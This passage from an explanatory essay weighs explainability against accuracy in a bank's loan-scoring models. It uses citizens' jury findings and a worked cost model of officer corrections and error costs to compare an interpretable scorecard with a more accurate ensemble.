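People seem to give explainability more weight outside medicine. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members who spent five days on the subject. The jurors chose between three AI systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability. They favoured accuracy in the two healthcare scenarios, but in the other two they valued explainability at least as much, partly because it would help people learn and improve their future prospects. That reason applies well to someone refused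 a loan, who can act on the explanation, although 36 people are too few to represent a country.

Participants in these exercises could take the stated accuracy for granted. In practice, a bank may have measured accuracy on people unlike the applicant or against the wrong goal, so the participants' answers are better evidence of what people value than of which system they should trust.

Giving up performance for comprehension is justified only where comprehension prevents more harm than the extra errors cause, and the bank can work out where this is the case. Common advice, such as Hamilton Mann's in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, is to put explainability first where a wrong decision could do great harm, even if performance suffers. But high stakes also make each additional error more harmful.

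### The price of the scorecard

For every 1,000 applicants, the scorecard makes 130 errors and the ensemble 110, so choosing the scorecard costs the bank 20 extra errors. It can recover them if officers who understand the scorecard correct enough of its mistakes. It may also save money in other ways, for instance because refusals are easier to explain and faults are easier to repair. The scorecard's advantage per 1,000 applicants is:

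advantage = (n − 20) × L + S

Here L is the average cost of a wrong decision, and S is what the scorecard saves in other ways, minus any extra cost of having officers check its decisions. Officers' net corrections are the errors they fix minus the right decisions they wrongly change, and n is how many more net corrections they make with the scorecard than with the ensemble. The scorecard is the better choice if the result is above zero. The table shows when that happens if S is a saving of $10,000 or an extra cost of $10,000.

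| Net corrections per 1,000 applicants | Scorecard better if it saves $10,000 | Scorecard better if it costs $10,000 extra |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | When an error costs less than $500 | Never |
| 10 | When an error costs less than $1,000 | Never |
| 20 | Always | Never |
| 30 | Always | When an error costs more than $1,000 |
| 40 | Always | When an error costs more than $500 |

High stakes therefore favour the scorecard if officers make more than 20 net corrections, and the ensemble if they make fewer.

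Twenty corrections are only 15% of the scorecard's errors, but the officers also see its 870 right decisions, and every one they reverse is a new error. If they reverse 2% of these, they add about 17 errors and have to catch 37, or 29% of the scorecard's errors, to match the ensemble. If they reverse 5%, they have to catch 49%. Officers could also catch some of the ensemble's errors from their own experience. If they caught 15% of those and never reversed a right decision, they would need to catch 28% of the scorecard's errors to match it.

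There is little evidence that loan officers would do this well. People who could see the apartment formula were no better at catching its worst mistake, and sometimes slightly worse. In Haag's analysis, explanations barely improved decisions. Until the bank has tested its own officers, it should assume that n is close to zero, which leaves S as the only justification for the scorecard.

Suppose a bad loan costs the bank $5,000 and a wrongful refusal costs it $500 in lost business. The scorecard's ten extra bad loans and ten extra wrongful refusals then cost $55,000. If there are no net corrections, the scorecard would have to save the bank more than $55 per applicant in other ways to be worth using. It seems unlikely to save that much on explaining refusals alone, but it might if the ensemble exposed the bank to lawsuits or concealed a serious fault.

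The $500 covers only the bank's loss from a wrongful refusal. The applicant may also lose a job because she couldn't buy a car. Counting her loss makes the scorecard look worse, since it wrongly refuses ten more people. It also makes a clear reason for refusal more valuable, because an applicant who knows what to change may get the loan next time.

The 20-error difference is also only an estimate from one sample. If the two models disagree on 200 of the 1,000 applicants, the ensemble could really make up to 48 fewer errors than the scorecard, or up to eight more. The bank could find out at little expense whether the scorecard is less accurate by testing both models on several thousand more past loans.
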